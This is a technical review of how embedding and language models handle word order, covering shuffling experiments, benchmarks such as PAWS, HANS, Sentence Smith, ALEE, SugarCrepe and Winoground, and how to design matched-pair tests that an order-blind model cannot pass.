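For retrieval, averaging may be a bigger problem than ignoring word order. BM25, a decades-old formula, ranks documents by how often they contain the words of a query, giving rare words more weight. It also ignores word order, yet Malashenko and colleagues found that it beats StaRSE on the Russian retrieval tasks by 46.5 to 39.1. Averaging must therefore lose useful information about which words a document contains.

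On a separate test with long Russian documents, BM25 scored 70.0 and StaRSE 51.7. The best of six transformers scored 58.5, although the transformer scores come from another developer's report. But on the ordinary retrieval tasks, BM25 scored 46.5 and GigaEmbeddings 81.4.

### Embeddings of shuffled and reversed text

A shuffling test isolates word order better than these comparisons do. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one in *ReverseEOL* on LLaMA-2-7B, a generative language model not specially trained for embeddings. They prompted the model to give each text's meaning in one word, and took its internal vector at the point where it would produce that word. They repeated this with the text's words in reverse order, and again with them in random order.

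There were three versions of the prompt. The "step by step" version includes an instruction to think first, and the "main ideas" version includes a note that subjects and actions usually matter most. The table gives average scores on seven similarity datasets, including SICK, and on 32 MTEB datasets for classification, pair classification, clustering, reranking and retrieval.

| Prompt | Similarity: original / reversed / shuffled | Other tasks: original / reversed / shuffled |
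|---|---|---|
| Basic | 74.9 / 71.3 / 65.7 | 44.6 / 44.5 / 43.3 |
| Step by step | 77.2 / 72.6 / 68.9 | 46.6 / 46.2 / 45.1 |
| Main ideas | 77.1 / 73.2 / 68.2 | 47.3 / 46.4 / 45.1 |

Shuffling lowers scores by eight or nine points on similarity tasks but by only one or two on the other tasks. Reversal lowers them less, perhaps because it keeps neighbouring words together and the prompt includes a note that the text is reversed.

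The small losses on the other tasks suggest that most of LLaMA-2's performance there doesn't depend on word order. But it did poorly on some of these tasks even before the words were shuffled. With the basic prompt it scored only 26.9 on retrieval, so shuffling couldn't lower its score much. A model that is good at retrieval might lose more.

LLaMA-2's losses on similarity when text is shuffled probably exaggerate the need for word order, because the model was trained only on normal text. A model designed to work without word order can get much more from the words. The static model of Wada and colleagues averages 76.2 on the same seven datasets, ten points more than LLaMA-2 scores on shuffled text with the basic prompt, and slightly more than it scores on the original text. The two papers use different evaluation code, but that is unlikely to account for ten points.

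Adding a shuffled copy of a text can even improve its embedding. When Lin and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the original and shuffled texts, the basic prompt's scores rose from 74.9 to 76.7 on similarity and from 44.6 to 48.2 on the other tasks. GPT-style models process each word using only the words before it, so a second order gives each word a different context. Using a reversed copy instead raised the scores further, to 78.7 and 49.9.

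### What a lower cosine after shuffling means

Other researchers measure how much shuffling a text changes its embedding, without testing the embedding on a task. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) cut texts into blocks of eight, four, two or one words and shuffled the blocks. They then averaged the word vectors of each shuffled text and computed the cosine similarity between that average and the original text's.

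With BERT, the cosine fell from 0.89 when Du and Ma shuffled blocks of eight words to 0.72 when they shuffled single words. With T5, another transformer, it fell from 0.91 to 0.73. When they averaged T5's static input vectors instead, the cosine stayed near 0.90 at every block size.

Shuffling the same static vectors doesn't change their plain average, so the cosine should be exactly 1, and word order can't explain the 0.1 shortfall. Shuffling may have changed how the software split the text into tokens or where it cut off long texts. Whatever caused the shortfall may also have lowered the figures for BERT and T5, so only the further fall as the blocks get smaller is good evidence of sensitivity to order.

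The size of the fall also depends on how one measures it. In a related test, Du and Ma fully shuffled the words and found a cosine of 0.78 using T5's complete vectors, but 0.97 when they kept only the 32 directions with the most variation. The averages for GPT-2 and RoBERTa also moved less than those for BERT and T5, although GPT-2 and RoBERTa can use word order. This could be because all of a model's embeddings share a large component.

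Sensitivity to shuffling also varies by type of model. *SOL* (2026) introduces a measure of the distance between two collections of texts. With each of four generative language models, shuffling words increased this distance about as much as inserting stray markers did. With some text encoders, shuffling increased it much less than the markers did.

A lower cosine after shuffling shows that a model is sensitive to word order, but not that it understands what the order means. A recurrent network with random weights has learned nothing about English, yet it would also give a shuffled sentence a different embedding. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* reports that the similarity between two models' representations fell to 0.21 when one model was given word lists, about the same as when it was given shuffled sentences. That drop shows that the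 models respond to sentence structure, but not whether they can tell who did what.

An embedding can also change a lot without becoming less useful. Lin and colleagues measured how similarly the embeddings of the original and reordered texts were arranged, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity was only about 0.7, compared with over 0.9 when the prompt changed but the text didn't. Yet with the basic prompt, reversing the text lowered the average score on the 32 non-similarity datasets by 0.1 points.

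A model that captures how word order affects meaning should change a sentence's embedding more for some reorderings than for others. "Suddenly the cat ran" should stay close to "the cat suddenly ran", while "the dog bit the man" should move away from "the man bit the dog". Random shuffling can't test this, because a shuffled sentence usually has no correct cosine similarity to the original.

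## How do models do on tests where word order decides the answer?

Several groups have built tests from grammatical sentences that share most or all of their words but mean different things. Models that score well on the standard tasks usually do badly on these tests at first. After training on several thousand examples, order-sensitive models can get many of the items right, but order-blind models mostly can't.

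### PAWS: paraphrases with swapped words

Ordinary data contains few sentences whose word order decides the answer. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found in *PAWS* that only about 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 question pairs in QQP have the same words in both questions. About 80% of those are paraphrases, which leaves around 200 pairs, or one in 2,000, where the different word order changes the meaning.

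Zhang and colleagues therefore made new pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences:

1. Software labels each word with its part of speech, and each name as a person, place or organisation. The labels form a template.
2. The software refills the template with the sentence's own words, putting each word in a slot of its own kind. A language model guides the search for the most natural result that differs from the original.
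3. The new sentence stays in the set only if the language model rates it nearly as probable as the original.

Swapping two words turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable swap. Five people then judged whether the sentences in each pair were paraphrases, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

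Most swaps changed the meaning, so 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. To get more paraphrases with different word order, Zhang and colleagues translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which preserved the meaning 95% of the time. They also paired swapped sentences with back-translated ones, so a model can't identify paraphrases just by their translated wording. The final Quora set has 12,665 pairs, 31% of them paraphrases, and the final Wikipedia set has 65,401 pairs, 44% of them paraphrases.

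The table gives accuracy on QQP and on the Quora version of PAWS. DAM, the word-matching model from the entailment experiments, ignores word order, while ESIM and DIIN take it into account.

| Model | QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP only | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for words and word pairs | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
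| DAM (order-blind) | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

On QQP, DAM beats two of the order-sensitive models. Without training on PAWS, every model scores below 40% on it, because they all label most pairs that share many of their words as paraphrases.

A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% in the last column, and only DIIN and BERT beat that. DAM's gain of 34 points may come largely from learning to reject more pairs. DAM may also have learned which words make a swap likely to matter, since swapping two cities changes the meaning of a sentence with "from" and "to" but often not one with "and".

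The first row isn't a fair test of a bag of words. That model uses pairs of neighbouring words, so it captures some word order. Zhang and colleagues also counted any pair of sentences with a cosine similarity above 0.5 as paraphrases, and two sentences with the same words will almost always score above that, whatever their order.

The Wikipedia version allows a better comparison. DAM scored 57.1%, barely above the 55.8% for always answering "not a paraphrase". Zhang and colleagues then replaced its static word vectors with the outputs of an LSTM, which depend on word order, and its score rose to 68.6%. With an earlier round of training on automatically labelled pairs, from a collection of 656,000, the original DAM scored 55.8%, the LSTM version 88.8% and BERT 91.9%. The LSTM also adds capacity, but capacity alone can't help a model that ignores word order distinguish sentences made of the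 same words.

Training on PAWS made BERT much better at handling word order, but its accuracy on QQP, an ordinary benchmark, stayed at 90.5%. InferSent showed the same pattern when Dasgupta and colleagues trained it on their comparison sentences.

Models can apply some of what they learn from PAWS to new material. Zhang and colleagues measured how well DIIN ranks paraphrases above other pairs. On the Wikipedia version of PAWS, it scored 46.0 after training on QQP alone, 70.5 after adding the Quora version of PAWS, and 92.9 after adding the Wikipedia version instead.

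### Can a model pass PAWS without understanding the sentences?

Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, argue that PAWS gives away some of its answers through the distance between swapped words. They define the relative distance as

(places the first swapped word moves) / (length of the longer sentence).

In one pair, the word "specific" moves four places and the longer sentence has 14 tokens, counting punctuation, so the distance is 4/14, or 0.29. Short swaps tend to preserve the meaning, and long ones tend to change it. A linear classifier given only this distance scored 71.3% on the Quora version, while five fine-tuned transformers scored between 80% and 91%.

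Yu and Ettinger describe the classifier's accuracy as comparably good, but it is only about two points above the 69% that always answering "not a paraphrase" would score. Even that margin is uncertain, because the 69% comes from the whole dataset and the 677 test pairs may contain slightly fewer paraphrases. The distance cue is real, but it can't explain a score of 91%.

They also found that the transformers rejected more pairs when the swap was longer. This is weak evidence that the models relied on distance, because a model that labeled every pair correctly would show the same pattern.

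Their other objection is that training on PAWS doesn't improve how models represent phrases. The measure comes from Yu and Ettinger's *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020) and uses human similarity ratings, from 0 to 1, for 410 pairs of two-word phrases that differ only in order. People rated the similarity of "law school" and "school law" at 0.38, and that of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81. A model that ignores word order can't reproduce these differences.

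The five transformers tracked human ratings well on the full set of 3,345 phrase pairs, most of which differ in their words. On the reversed pairs, the correlation often fell to about zero. Fine-tuning on PAWS lowered the correlation slightly further for most models. Fine-tuning on SST, which labels the sentiment of individual phrases as well as sentences, raised BERT's highest correlation from about 0.2 to 0.39.

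Success on PAWS doesn't guarantee better embeddings of short phrases, but that doesn't mean the models solved PAWS by a trick. A fine-tuned transformer processes both sentences together and can learn to compare the positions of their words without changing how it represents either sentence on its own. Two-word noun phrases also don't test whether a model can tell who did what to whom.

### HANS: entailment with the same words

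McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether entailment models rely on three shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails anything made from its words. This wrongly gets from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This wrongly gets from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
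- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This wrongly gets from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

MNLI rewards all three shortcuts. Its training set has almost 393,000 items. The lexical overlap shortcut gives the right answer on 2,158 of them and the wrong one on 261, which is fewer than one in 1,000 of all training items. In about half of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can learn to treat them as a separate case without using word order.

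The HANS test set has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcut gives the right answer in only half of the templates. McCoy and colleagues chose words so that every sentence is plausible. A judge can call a lawyer as easily as a lawyer can call a judge, so knowledge of the world doesn't reveal the answer.

They trained four models on MNLI: DAM, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, a network that combines words along the sentence's grammatical tree. The table gives accuracy on the lexical overlap items where the correct answer is "not entailed". Guessing would give 50%.

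| Change from premise to hypothesis | DAM | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" → "The banker called the tourists" | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
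| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39 |

On the lexical overlap items where the answer is "entailed", the models were right 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the type, because they labelled nearly everything as entailed. On role swaps, BERT gave the same wrong answers as DAM, although BERT can use word order and DAM can't.

BERT's failure comes mainly from its training. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training set, BERT, ESIM and SPINN did very well on new examples from the same templates, but DAM still did badly on the types that require word order. The extra examples slightly raised MNLI accuracy for BERT (from 84.1% to 84.4%) and ESIM (from 77.3% to 77.6%), but lowered DAM's from 72.4% to 66.0%. Some of the added examples have the same words but opposite answers, which an order-blind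 model like DAM can't fit. Training on them may have made its other answers worse. SPINN also lost three points, though, so order-blindness may not be the only cause.

To check whether the models had just memorised templates, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training. After one such run, BERT, ESIM and SPINN got 100% on role swaps they had not trained on, and DAM got 1%. The 100% scores suggest real learning, but the same models also became much worse at some unfamiliar items where the answer is "entailed". BERT fell from 98% to 20% and ESIM from 95% to 23% on items such as "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager", which entails "The judges saw the athlete". The models may partly have replaced one shortcut with another, answering "not entailed" to unfamiliar sentences with high overlap.

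The added examples also improved BERT's accuracy on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison sentences, greatly on short sentences and slightly on long ones. Those sentences use different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS, so BERT had learned more than the HANS templates.

The items are harder for people than they look. Three linguists averaged 97%, but 95 online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well whether the answer was "entailed" (75%) or "not entailed" (77%), so they don't seem to have relied on the models' shortcuts.

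HANS tests more than word order. In some of its constituent items, a single word decides the answer. For example, "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that they resigned, but "Probably the lawyers resigned" doesn't. A model that ignores word order could learn the difference from "certainly" and "probably". Scores on the role swaps and passives are therefore better evidence of whether a model uses word order than the overall score is.

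### Embeddings and jumbled sentences

Embedding models face a harder task than BERT does on PAWS, because they must turn each sentence into a vector before comparing the two. Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker (2023) ran an early test of this in *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders*. They compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a jumbled copy, made by swapping up to three random pairs of words. They expected a good encoder to place the paraphrase closer to the original than the jumbled copy.

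For most sentences, all five encoders, including SBERT, InferSent and the Universal Sentence Encoder, placed the original closer to its jumbled copy than to its paraphrase. SBERT did so despite having averaged 86.9% on seven SentEval tasks. But an encoder could represent word order quite well and still fail this test, because the jumbled copy contains all the original words and the paraphrase usually doesn't.

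PAWS gives a fairer comparison because its paraphrases and non-paraphrases both share most of their words. Mahajan and colleagues report that SBERT's average cosine similarity on QQP was 0.87 for paraphrases and 0.56 for non-paraphrases. On the Wikipedia version of PAWS, the averages were 0.97 and 0.96. Changes in word order clearly moved SBERT's embeddings very little, but the averages don't show how often it would rank paraphrases above non-paraphrases, since a small difference could still be consistent.

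### Swapping roles in a meaning graph

More recent tests replace the jumbled copy with a grammatical sentence that has a different meaning, called a foil. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, make foils in four steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a graph of its meaning. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph has a node for the biting, with one link to the snake as the biter and another to the tiger as the bitten.
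2. A rule edits the graph. A role swap exchanges the snake and the tiger.
3. A generator turns the edited graph back into a sentence, "The tiger bites the snake".
4. An entailment model compares the new sentence with the original. Only sentences that it labels as contradictions with over 90% confidence stay in the test.

The last step removes edits that don't change the meaning, such as swapping the names in "Anna married Ben". It may also make the test easier. If the entailment model fails to detect some role swaps, as BERT did on HANS, the filter discards them and keeps the more obvious ones.

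Each test item consists of a sentence s, a true paraphrase p and a foil f. The score is triplet accuracy, the share of items for which

similarity(s, p) > similarity(s, f).

Guessing gives 0.5. An order-blind model can't get an item right if the foil has exactly the same words as the original.

Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models with five kinds of edit. The models got role swaps wrong 20.8% of the time, negation 29.2% and antonyms 31.0%. Model rankings on this test correlated only moderately with rankings on MTEB (0.54). The best model on this test, sentence-t5-large, ranked 16th of the 29 on MTEB, and the top MTEB model ranked 19th here. These rankings combine all five kinds of edit, so they don't isolate word order.

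The role swaps don't isolate word order either. The software swaps two random nodes, which may not be the one who acts and the one acted on, and the generator often rewords the sentence. For example, it turned "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, found the gold" into "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold". A model could detect the misspelt town without detecting any change of role.

One of the 29 models, komninos, appears to be a plain average of static word vectors, which would make it blind to word order. It scored 91.4% on the items made from PAWS paraphrases, or about 149 errors in 1,737 items. About 321 of those items are role swaps, so even if every error was on a role swap, komninos got more than half of the role swaps right. If it does ignore word order, it could have done this only through differences in wording.

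A triplet score depends as much on how heavily the true paraphrase was reworded as on the foil. On a second set of items, with paraphrases written by ChatGPT, komninos scored 32.6%. Those paraphrases share far fewer words with the originals than the PAWS paraphrases do (an average overlap of 0.40 versus 0.90), so a model that compares words usually gives the foil the higher similarity score.

### Role swaps across languages

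Michail, Psychias and colleagues extended the method to more than 275 languages in *ALEE* (2026). They wanted a stricter test than ordinary similarity scores, which can be high because sentences share words or topics. For that point they cite *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2025), which compares transformers with methods based on semantic parsing on STS3k, a deliberately difficult similarity dataset.

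In ALEE, the true match is a translation. A model compares, for example, a German sentence with its English original and with an English foil, and should place the original closer. Role swaps in ALEE always exchange the one who acts and the one acted on. The filter is also looser than the one in *Sentence Smith*. It rejects a foil if the original and the foil entail each other, or if the entailment model gives entailment in either direction a probability above 0.8.

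Michail and colleagues built the test from three collections of translated texts, with 333 to 377 role swaps in each. The table gives triplet accuracy as a percentage for nine of their 17 models, averaged over all languages in each collection.

| Embedding model | Negation, 200 languages | Role swap, 200 languages | Role swap, 61 languages | Role swap, 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.3 | 82.8 |
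| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 94.5 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| bge-m3 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88.0 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 70.7 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 84.9 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 87.1 | 76.5 | 82.6 | 67.5 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 79.9 | 65.1 |
| paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base | 81.1 | 70.0 | 77.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.5 | 68.2 | 72.5 | 63.1 |

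On average, the 17 models scored three to six points lower on role swaps than on negation, depending on the collection. This makes sense if the models rely partly on which words occur, since negation usually adds a word and a pure role swap doesn't. But LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, did slightly better on role swaps than on negation in two of the three collections.

*Sentence Smith* found the opposite order of difficulty: models made more errors on negation than on role swaps. The two tests define role swaps differently, filter with different strictness, and cover mostly different models. They also differ in whether the true match is a paraphrase or a translation, so it is unclear whether role swaps are harder than negation in general.

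ALEE has the same problem with rewording. One original sentence is about tidal forces between a galaxy's dark matter and the Milky Way's. In the foil, the tide looks at effects and the team forces the galaxy's dark matter to darken. The foil doesn't mention the Milky Way, so a model could match the translation to the original without noticing who did what. Michail and colleagues inspected 200 foils from each collection and judged at least 99% valid, but they count this foil as valid too, because they were checking for a change in meaning, not for identical wording.

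We can't tell how many of the role swaps a bag-of-words model would get right, because all 17 models can use word order. The averages also depend on how well a model handles each language. In the 200-language collection, scores correlated at 0.77 with the amount of text for each language in a common training corpus. A model that handles a language poorly will score little better than chance, so an average of 70% over 200 languages doesn't mean that the model gets the roles wrong in 30% of English sentences.

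### Generative models

The Qwen3 models in ALEE are built on generative language models, and they improve with size. On role swaps in 200 languages, the versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 68.2%, 75.4% and 82.1%. Even the largest scored below LaBSE, which has roughly a tenth as many parameters.

These scores measure the information that remains after a model turns a sentence into a single vector. A generative model answering a question such as "Who bit whom?" can instead use its representation of every word, and if the question involves two sentences, it can compare them directly. The same difference may explain much of the contrast on the Wikipedia version of PAWS, where BERT reached over 90% by processing both sentences together while SBERT's average cosines differed by 0.01. BERT had also trained on PAWS, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a good reason not to infer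 from a weak embedding score that a generative model misunderstands the sentence.

The PAWS and HANS results above come from 2019 models fine-tuned to choose between labels, and *Sentence Smith* and ALEE score only embeddings, so none of them shows how accurately a current generative model answers questions about role swaps. Running PAWS and HANS on newer models wouldn't settle this, because both have been public since 2019 and a model may have seen the items and their answers in training. Newly generated sentences avoid that risk, and researchers could ask a generative model directly who did what instead of computing a similarity score.

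## What would a test of order-dependent meaning need?

A high score doesn't show that a model uses word order if a model without access to order could have reached it too. Test designers can rule this out by including the same words in two orders, each with a different correct answer. Without such pairs, they can't calculate how well an order-blind model could do.

### The best score without word order

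An order-blind model must give the same answer to every item with the same bag of words. Its best strategy is to choose whichever answer is most often correct for that bag. If P(y | bag) is the share of items with that bag whose correct answer is y, the highest accuracy the model can reach is

E[max over y of P(y | bag)],

where E is the average over all items. Suppose that a test asks whether the dog did the biting, and that the answer is "yes" for 90 of every 100 sentences made from "the", "dog", "bit", "the" and "man". The model does best by always answering "yes" to that bag, which is right 90% of the time. Sometimes answering "no" at random would only lower its expected score.

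Ordinary datasets can't reveal this ceiling, because nearly every bag occurs only once. If every bag occurred only once, a table listing each bag with its answer would score 100%. In a dataset of 10,000 items with five pairs that share a bag but have opposite answers, and no other repeated bags, the table would get five items wrong and score 99.95%. The score is that high mostly because two sentences rarely contain exactly the same words. In a much larger sample, more bags would recur with different answers, and the ceiling would fall.

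A trained bag-of-words model can't learn such a table from separate training data, so its score is only a lower bound on the ceiling. On MNLI, for example, BoW-BERT scored far higher than averaged GloVe vectors, though neither used the original word order.

### Matched pairs

Two items form a matched pair if they have the same bag of words but different correct answers. Suppose a test has 200 such pairs, and every item is answered "yes" or "no". A deterministic model that ignores word order will give both items in a pair the same answer, whatever its size, training or knowledge of the world, because it treats them as the same input. It therefore gets exactly one item right in each pair, scoring 50% on the 400 items but 0% on pairs, where both answers must be right.

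Someone flipping a coin for each item would also get about 50% of the items right, but would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs, usually between 38 and 62 out of 200. A model that gets both right in only ten pairs is therefore not guessing at random, and is probably giving both orders the same answer.

The item score doesn't determine the pair score. A model with 280 of the 400 items right (70%) could have both items right in as few as 80 pairs or as many as 140. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) works out which pair scores are possible for a given accuracy. It uses the term "consistency" for the share of sets in which a model gets every item right.

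Scoring items in sets isn't enough to make a test depend on word order. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to items from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. One edit replaced "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career, which reversed the order of events. A bag-of-words model could detect that edit from the new word. The 50% ceiling applies only if the edit reorders the words and changes nothing else, since even a changed capital letter or comma can let the model exceed it.

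### Tasks with two sentences

In a paraphrase or entailment task, an order-blind model receives two bags of words, one for each sentence. Its accuracy is capped at 50% only if each pair of bags appears equally often with both labels.

If a paraphrase test contains only swaps, such as "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris", none of the pairs are paraphrases, so an order-blind model could score 100% by always answering "not a paraphrase". The designers could fix this by also pairing "flights from Paris to Rome" with "flights to Rome from Paris". This pair uses the same words as the first but is a paraphrase, so an order-blind model must give both pairs the same answer and can get only one right.

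Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison sentences meet this condition. "X is more Y than Z" entails "Z is less Y than X" and contradicts "X is less Y than Z", and the two hypotheses contain the same words. PAWS doesn't match its items this way, so its design didn't guarantee the low score that DAM, which ignores word order, got on the Wikipedia version.

The ceiling also depends on the balance of labels. If the same pair of bags is labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction equally often, the ceiling is one-third. If the pair is labeled entailment three times and contradiction once, the ceiling is three-quarters.

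### Reordered captions that give themselves away

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO, a large test of word order that uses photographs and captions. In 23,937 items, a model has to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another 28,748, the wrong caption swaps two attributes, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. In two more sets, based on the COCO and Flickr30k caption collections, the model has to pick the original caption over four reordered copies.

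But people can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing a photograph. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the captions, without images, on two models, one that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. The table compares the better of the two with the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

| ARO task | Guessing | Best CLIP model | Better text-only model |
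|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 53.9 | 61.7 (plausibility) |
| Attributes | 50 | 63.4 | 82.6 (plausibility) |
| Original COCO caption | 20 | 44.9 | 74.3 (grammar) |
| Original Flickr30k caption | 20 | 52.5 | 76.3 (grammar) |

This casts doubt on the benefits of training with reordered captions. Hsieh and colleagues retested the CLIP model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained this way. On word swaps made by the older rules, it scored 94.4%, compared with 68.8% for a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same photographs without reordered captions. On more natural swaps, the scores were 75.3% and 70.8%, so the advantage shrank from about 26 points to 4.5. People scored 99.5%. The model had probably learned largely to recognise odd captions.

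The more natural swaps come from SugarCrepe, a test that Hsieh and colleagues built to remove these cues. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people discarded any that still described the photograph. The researchers then balanced the remaining items for plausibility and grammar at the same time. For example, if the correct caption was more plausible by a certain amount in 30 items and the wrong one by the same amount in 12, they would keep 12 of each. Afterwards, both text-only models scored almost exactly 50%.

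Only 912 of SugarCrepe's 7,512 items are swaps. The others replace or add words, so a bag-of-words model could solve them. The best CLIP models got 67.5% of object swaps and 74.9% of attribute swaps right, while people got 99% and 100%.

Many items in the balanced test, SugarCrepe, could still be answered without the images. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a caption-writing model and tested it without images. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for a standard CLIP model that received the images. The caption-writing model also scored higher on object swaps (74.4% to 61.4%) and attribute swaps (78.4% to 64.0%).

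The likely reason is that people wrote the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, and the two kinds of text differ in ways the filters didn't detect. The grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues used as a filter was trained on CoLA and averaged 52.7% in the retest, while similar models trained on MRPC and QQP averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking both captions from the same source and requiring models to match several captions to several images.

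### Scoring whole groups

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and much smaller test, used that kind of matching. It has 400 items written by hand, each with two photographs and two captions, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption is right for only one of the photographs, so a text-only model that always picks the more plausible caption will be wrong for one photograph.

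Let s(C, I) be the similarity that a model gives to caption C and image I, where C₀ belongs with I₀ and C₁ with I₁. A model earns the text score if it ranks the right caption higher for both images:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).

It earns the image score if it ranks the right image higher for both captions:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).

The group score requires both, so the two correct combinations must have the highest similarities of the four. With random similarities, this happens one time in six.

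| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random similarities | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL (best group score in 2022) | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Any order-blind model, if the words are identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from the formulas. An order-blind model gives both captions the same similarity to any image, so both text comparisons are ties, which count as failures. The image score requires a model to rank I₀ above I₁ for one caption and below it for the other, but an order-blind model ranks the images the same way for both captions.

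This helps explain how a model can score below chance. If reordering a caption barely changes the similarities, the model will usually rate the same photograph higher for both captions and fail on the image score. Tiny differences between the captions' similarities could still give it a text score of about 25%. CLIP's scores have roughly this pattern, though a model could rate one photograph much higher for other reasons.

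Newer models of CLIP's type still score badly. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 8.75 for CLIP and 13.25 for the largest version of Google's SigLIP 2. In *Test-Time Matching* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and Tang measured a score of 69.75 for GPT-4.1, a generative model.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do. They propose giving credit when the correct pairing has the higher total similarity:

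s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀) + s(C₀, I₁).

This cancels out any general bias toward one photograph or caption and raises the score expected from guessing to 50%. A small SigLIP model's score rose from 10.25 to 67, and GPT-4.1's rose from 69.75 to 91.38. The small model therefore has some information about which caption belongs with which photograph, but not enough to outweigh its other biases.

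Zhu and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4.1 surpassed human performance, but they compare its score of 91.38 under the new rule with the human group score of 85.5. The group score is stricter, so people would probably score higher under the new rule too.

A model can also fail on Winoground for reasons unrelated to word order. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, found that only 171 of the 400 items were free of complications such as blurry details, idioms and awkward wording. One caption describes a boat with "the water rests below the sail", and another item requires reading the French words for hot and cold. On the 38 items where an important detail was hard to see, CLIP's group score was zero.

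Some caption pairs don't contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model can tell them apart. For example, "presenting the watch" and "watching the present" are made from the same word parts, but the words differ. On the group of 26 items that includes this pair, CLIP's text score was 80.8, slightly above the human score of 76.9.

### Designing the items

Winoground's design also works without pictures. For example, the premises "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" can each be paired with the hypotheses "The pilot received thanks" and "The nurse received thanks", which gives four entailment items. Each sentence appears once with the label "entailed" and once with "not entailed", so no single sentence predicts the label. An order-blind model gets exactly two of the four right, and a model that guesses gets all four right one time in 16.

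The same method can cover other kinds of order-dependent meaning:

| What order determines | First premise | Second premise | Entailed only by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | The nurse thanked the pilot | The pilot thanked the nurse | The pilot received thanks |
| Scope of "not" | Tom was told not to wait | Tom was not told to wait | Someone told Tom not to wait |
| Attachment | The tall boy waved to the girl | The boy waved to the tall girl | The boy is tall |
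| Comparison | The train is slower than the bus | The bus is slower than the train | The bus is faster |
| Order of events | Mia paid before she ate | Mia ate before she paid | Mia paid first |
| Direction | The parcel went from Leeds to York | The parcel went from York to Leeds | The parcel ended up in York |

Each kind of swap needs its own score and enough items to make that score reliable. A pair score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points with 200 matched pairs and about 19 points with 26. Thrush and colleagues labelled 70 kinds of swap in their 400 items, too many kinds to compare reliably.

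Both premises must be grammatical and plausible. "The nurse thanked the pilot" is still plausible with the nouns swapped, but "the chef chopped the onion" becomes absurd. Balancing the labels would stop a model from using the absurdity as a cue, but the model might still get the item wrong because the sentence is strange.

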